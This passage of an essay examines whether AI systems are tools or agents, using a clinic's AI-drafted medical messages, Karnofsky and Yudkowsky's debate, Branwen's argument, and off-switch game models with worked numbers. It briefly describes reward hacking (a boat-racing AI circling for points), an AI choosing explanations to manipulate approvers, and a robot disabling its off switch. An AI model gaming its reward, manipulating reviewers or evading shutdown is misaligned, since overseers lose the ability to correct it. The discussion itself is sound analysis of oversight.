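What people call the system can also affect how they treat it. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes an experiment in which people played a repeated cooperation game with either a person or a bot. The researchers told them which it was, sometimes falsely. Bots were better than people at getting players to cooperate, but lost this advantage when players learned they were playing with a bot. The players weren't reviewing anyone's work, but a clinic that introduces its software as "your new colleague" might well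 get different reviews from one that calls it "the drafting program", even if the drafts are identical.

### Goals, responsibility and legal status

People who disagree about whether an AI is an agent may mean different things by the word. They may mean something that acts towards goals, something that can bear responsibility, or something the law should treat as acting for someone. An AI could fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others.

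Whether a system pursues goals depends on how it behaves. An AI that rephrases a question about fever when the patient ignores it is pursuing a goal in a modest sense. The goal may not be the one its makers intended. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a system that OpenAI rewarded for scoring points in a boat-racing video game. It learned to collect points by going round in circles and never finished the race. A medical AI rewarded for short interviews might similarly learn to stop before asking whether the pain had moved.

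Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare this with an employment contract, which can never cover every situation. Unlike a human employee, an AI in principle has no interests beyond the goal its designer sets. But the goal a designer specifies usually differs from what the designer wants, so conflicts arise anyway. People also use law and custom to fill gaps in their instructions. Someone who has promised to deliver peas on Tuesday knows without being told that the buyer won't pay for rotten ones. An AI has to acquire that background knowledge somehow. The doctor therefore has a reason to check the AI's work even if the AI has no ambitions of its own.

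Bearing responsibility takes more than having goals. A guide dog acts towards goals, but people don't hold it responsible for its mistakes. Someone who is answerable for an action can recognise the reasons against it, explain it truthfully, and make amends. A language model can produce an explanation on request, but the explanation may not describe what led to the draft. Yasseri and colleagues warn against assuming that machines have human intentions or moral commitments just because their behaviour looks familiar. If nobody else is to blame for a harm, calling the AI responsible would not close the responsibility gap.

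The legal question is which arrangement works best, and the answer needn't depend on what goes on inside the machine. Companies are legal persons although they have no minds. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes an abstract by the economist Shruti Rajagopalan, who notes that nonhuman legal persons, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, have existed for two thousand years. They have always acted through human officeholders who can be questioned, prosecuted and replaced under the law. Some AI agents now act with no identifiable human in that position, and Rajagopalan argues that making them legal persons is neither necessary nor sufficient to fix this. The clinic already has such a human, so it has even less need to settle the AI's legal status.

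In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) also separate an AI's legal status from the question of who is responsible for its conduct. They would let courts treat an AI's actions as intentional for particular legal purposes without granting it personhood. According to a summary by the law firm Jones Walker, the people or institutions responsible could include the AI's developers and users.

### Risky agents without intentions

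Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, offer the most direct proposal for combining the two views. They start by noting that many legal rules depend on what someone intended or knew, so a company might escape them by having software do the work. In the United States, for example, a public figure suing for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, but a language model that falsely attributes a list of crimes to that person has no such state of mind.

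Ayres and Balkin would close the loophole with objective standards. The law could presume that an AI program intends the reasonably foreseeable consequences of what it does, or could hold its conduct to a standard of reasonable care. Either way, the people and organisations that design or use the program would be responsible. The usual argument for looking at a person's actual state of mind is that it protects freedom. A journalist who could be punished for any honest mistake might stop writing about powerful people. That argument doesn't apply to a program, which has no such freedom to protect and isn't silenced by fear.

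Under Ayres and Balkin's proposal, people would answer for what an AI does on their behalf, and also for training or supervising it carelessly. Nobody could lower their duty of care by replacing a human with an AI. If the clinic would have been liable for a nurse who recorded a moving pain as "diffuse cramps", it would also be liable if software wrote the note. Anyone who passes on an AI's output would have to take reasonable steps to verify it, although Ayres and Balkin accept that this duty could become lighter once errors are rare.

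The proposal is attractive because it doesn't require a court to decide whether an AI has a mind. But it leaves open whether the court should treat the AI like an employee or a product. When Ayres and Balkin discuss defamation, they compare the language model to a defectively designed product and reject the comparison with a careless journalist. The choice might decide whether the patient with appendicitis wins. If the court treats the AI like an employee, he can argue that no careful nurse would have written that note. If it treats the AI like a product, he has to show something wrong with the design, and one bad note may not be enough.

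### Karnofsky's tool and Yudkowsky's reply

The idea of making AI safe by having it only give advice is older than language models. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, set it out in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with dangerous AI. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the argument. Tools and agents both calculate which action would score highest on some measure. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool displays it, along with its likely results and the alternatives. Google Maps is a tool in this sense because it suggests a route the driver can reject, and it has no reason to trick the driver into accepting. Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always make a system display an action instead of executing it.

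Human approval applies this idea by having the AI show its message to the doctor instead of sending it. Karnofsky also considered the objection that collecting data is a kind of action. He replied that a tool could work from a fixed set of data and suggest what else to collect, and that people could stop reviewing some of these suggestions once they had proved reliable. The Utah pilots also drop reviews as confidence grows. By Karnofsky's definition, the clinic's AI goes beyond a pure tool before it writes anything, because nobody approves its questions to the patient.

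Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that displaying a plan is much harder than it sounds. If a player asks why a chess computer recommends a pawn move, the full answer is a search through billions of possible positions. If an AI proposes a DNA sequence for a protein to cure cancer, people may be unable to verify that the protein will fold as predicted. They could require understandable plans, but someone would then have to define "understandable" precisely enough to program. A system that chose its explanations by their effect on the listener might end up manipulating people.

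Yudkowsky was right that people may be asked to approve plans they can't judge. But people can sometimes judge a conclusion without retracing the reasoning behind it. The doctor can check a diagnosis of gastroenteritis by pressing on the patient's abdomen, without knowing how the AI reached it, and a laboratory can make a protein and see whether it works. Approval adds little when the approver can neither follow the reasoning nor test the result.

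Yudkowsky also admitted that he had made little progress in saying exactly what is gained when a human approves an AI's suggestion. The approver's marginal value, which can be zero, is one answer, at least where people can agree on how bad each kind of error is.

### Why tools become agents

Even if advice-only systems are safer, people may not keep them advice-only. Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that two pressures push people to turn them into agents. The first is economic. If a human check takes half the time needed for a decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed. In a clinic where the doctor spends forty seconds checking each draft, those forty seconds limit the pace whether the AI writes a draft in ten seconds or one. As the AI gets better, cutting the doctor's time becomes more tempting.

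Chess shows how far this can go. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players let the computer propose moves and chose among them. By around 2007, according to Branwen, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, including clicking the wrong square. People now contribute mainly by preparing opening moves.

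In chess, the computer has the whole position, so the human has no extra information to add. That makes chess a poor guide to cases where the doctor examines the patient, but a better one to cases where the doctor reads only what the AI has already read.

Branwen's second argument is that agents learn and reason better because they can choose what to look at. An AI that can ask a patient a follow-up question has an advantage over one that must work from a fixed form. An agent can also choose not to act when that is best, so in principle it can do at least as well as any tool. This assumes the agent has learned when to hold back, and an agent that does as well on average may not be as safe. Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow the shift to agents.

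Language models have since blurred the distinction further. Branwen added a note that GPT-3, which learned only by predicting text, was good at imitating agents. Developers now give such models access to other software and let them carry out many steps. Rajagopalan writes that AI agents already make transactions, publish, and act on outside systems without a human approving each step. Gervais and Nay draw on experiments in which agents persisted with goals and developed strategies.

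Karnofsky's expectation that advanced AI would work mainly as a tool hasn't held, but people can still separate drafting a conclusion from acting on it. One clinic can require a doctor to approve every message a model drafts, while another lets the same model send messages directly. Whether an AI is a tool therefore depends partly on the permissions people give it, which a clinic can change in an afternoon.

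### Why a machine might wait for permission

An AI that could send its message without asking might still do better to wait. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a human to either let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot's only aim is to do what is best for the human, but it isn't sure what that is.

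Suppose a robot's proposal is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A perfectly informed human would approve every good proposal and block every bad one, so waiting for the human's decision is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. Deferring is therefore worth 4 more than acting at once, because the human blocks the bad proposals that the robot can't recognise.

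Real people make mistakes. If the human wrongly rejects a share *e* of good proposals and wrongly approves the same share of bad ones, waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*.

Waiting is worth more than 2 only when *e* is below 0.4, which is also the chance that the proposal is bad. So when the stakes are equal, waiting is better than acting only if the human is wrong less often than the robot's proposals are. If 95% of the proposals were good, acting would be worth 9 and waiting 9.5 − 10*e*, so the human would have to be wrong less than 5% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off.

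Counting errors can mislead when some are worse than others. In the earlier example, the doctor's examinations of all 100 patients prevented most of the harm, but someone who looked only at how often she was wrong would conclude that she wasn't worth waiting for.

### Accepting a rejection without a reason

In this game the human never explains a rejection, and the robot doesn't need an explanation. Suppose the human is wrong 10% of the time and sees 100 proposals, of which 60 are good. The human rejects 6 of the good ones and 36 of the bad ones. Only 6 of the 42 rejected proposals, or about 14%, are good, so the robot should accept the decision. If the human were wrong 40% of the time, the rejected proposals would be 24 good ones and 24 bad ones, and a rejection would give the robot no reason to prefer stopping to going ahead.

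Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that even a robot that knows exactly what the human wants may lack a key fact the human has. The doctor who overrides a draft because of a husband's confidential phone call has such a fact. An AI that aims to help the patient should accept her override without hearing about the call, as long as she is usually right.

This doesn't mean a licensing board should accept it, since the board can't assume she is usually right. Silence can also harm later patients, because the AI can't determine whether it misread the pain or this patient lives too far from a hospital, so it may repeat the mistake.

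The argument for waiting is weaker when the human and the AI each know something the other doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes a person who wants an AI to delete some files. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the human knows which. The AI has code that works properly on only one version, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

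| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks first, the human's best policy is to say yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0, which is worth 1 on average. The human does better, with an average of 1.75, if the AI runs version 1.0 code without asking and asks only about version 2.0 code. So even an AI whose only goal is to help a perfectly rational person may do better by sometimes acting without asking.

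If the AI could report its code, the human could approve only the matching pairs, and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that when one side can pass on everything it knows, the other can safely make every decision. The transcript on the doctor's screen does this only if she has time to read it. Partial measures are less dependable, because giving the human more information or allowing only limited communication can make the AI's best policy less deferential.

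Both models assume that the AI wants what the human wants and that asking has no downside. In the first example, waiting is worth 5 if the human is wrong 10% of the time, and acting alone is worth 2, so asking is worthwhile only if it reduces the value of waiting by less than 3. The models also leave out the AI's influence on the person who judges its proposal. If a doctor approves everything, waiting is worth 2, the same as acting alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that their robot can learn what the human wants only by asking. A robot with another source of information might disable its off switch, find out for itself, and then decide.

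A clinic can block unapproved messages in software, so it doesn't have to rely on the AI's reasons for waiting for approval. However, g-AMIE's filter let some advice through.

### A paper signed by Claude

Scientific authorship is a useful test of the two views because authors take both credit and responsibility for their work. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, says that chatbots should not be listed as authors because they can't be responsible for a paper's accuracy and integrity. The humans who use them must take that responsibility, much as the tool view requires.

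On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a mathematics paper signed by its AI model, Claude. The paper settles the invariant subspace problem, which asks whether every operator of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space leaves some smaller part of that space unchanged. Antipov reports in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (2026) that Claude built one that doesn't, in a five-page proof. In *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Go Check Yourself reports that Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation. The auditors then ran a formal version of the proof through three independent proof checkers, programs that test every logical step, and it passed all three.

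If the researchers had signed as the only authors, they would have taken credit for an argument that they had confirmed but not found. Naming Claude as an author credits the work more accurately, but it is less clear who is responsible for the paper. An AI can carry out some of an author's duties. After Anthropic (2026) published an earlier paper by Claude on the Riemann zeta function in August, Claude revised it to make the proof clearer. Anthropic also posted Claude's explanation of how it had reached the result. But if a paper turned out to be wrong, any loss of reputation would fall on the company and the researchers who had vouched for it.

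Accountability matters less for a proof than for most other work, because readers can check the proof themselves. Accountability also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Go Check Yourself reports that in 2023 human authors posted two papers claiming the opposite of the new proof's conclusion.

The proof checker could confirm that the conclusion followed, but people still had to check that it answered the right question. Mathematicians had already found operators like Claude's on a broader class of spaces in the 1980s, so the auditors made sure that the formal statement was about the kind of space where the problem was still open.

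No program can check "gastroenteritis, treat at home" in the same way, so the patient needs someone who can take responsibility for the message, whoever or whatever wrote it. The clinic could tell him who wrote it and who is responsible for it with a line such as "Drafted by AI. Dr Shah read your full conversation and approved this advice." The doctor would have to make sure the second sentence was true.
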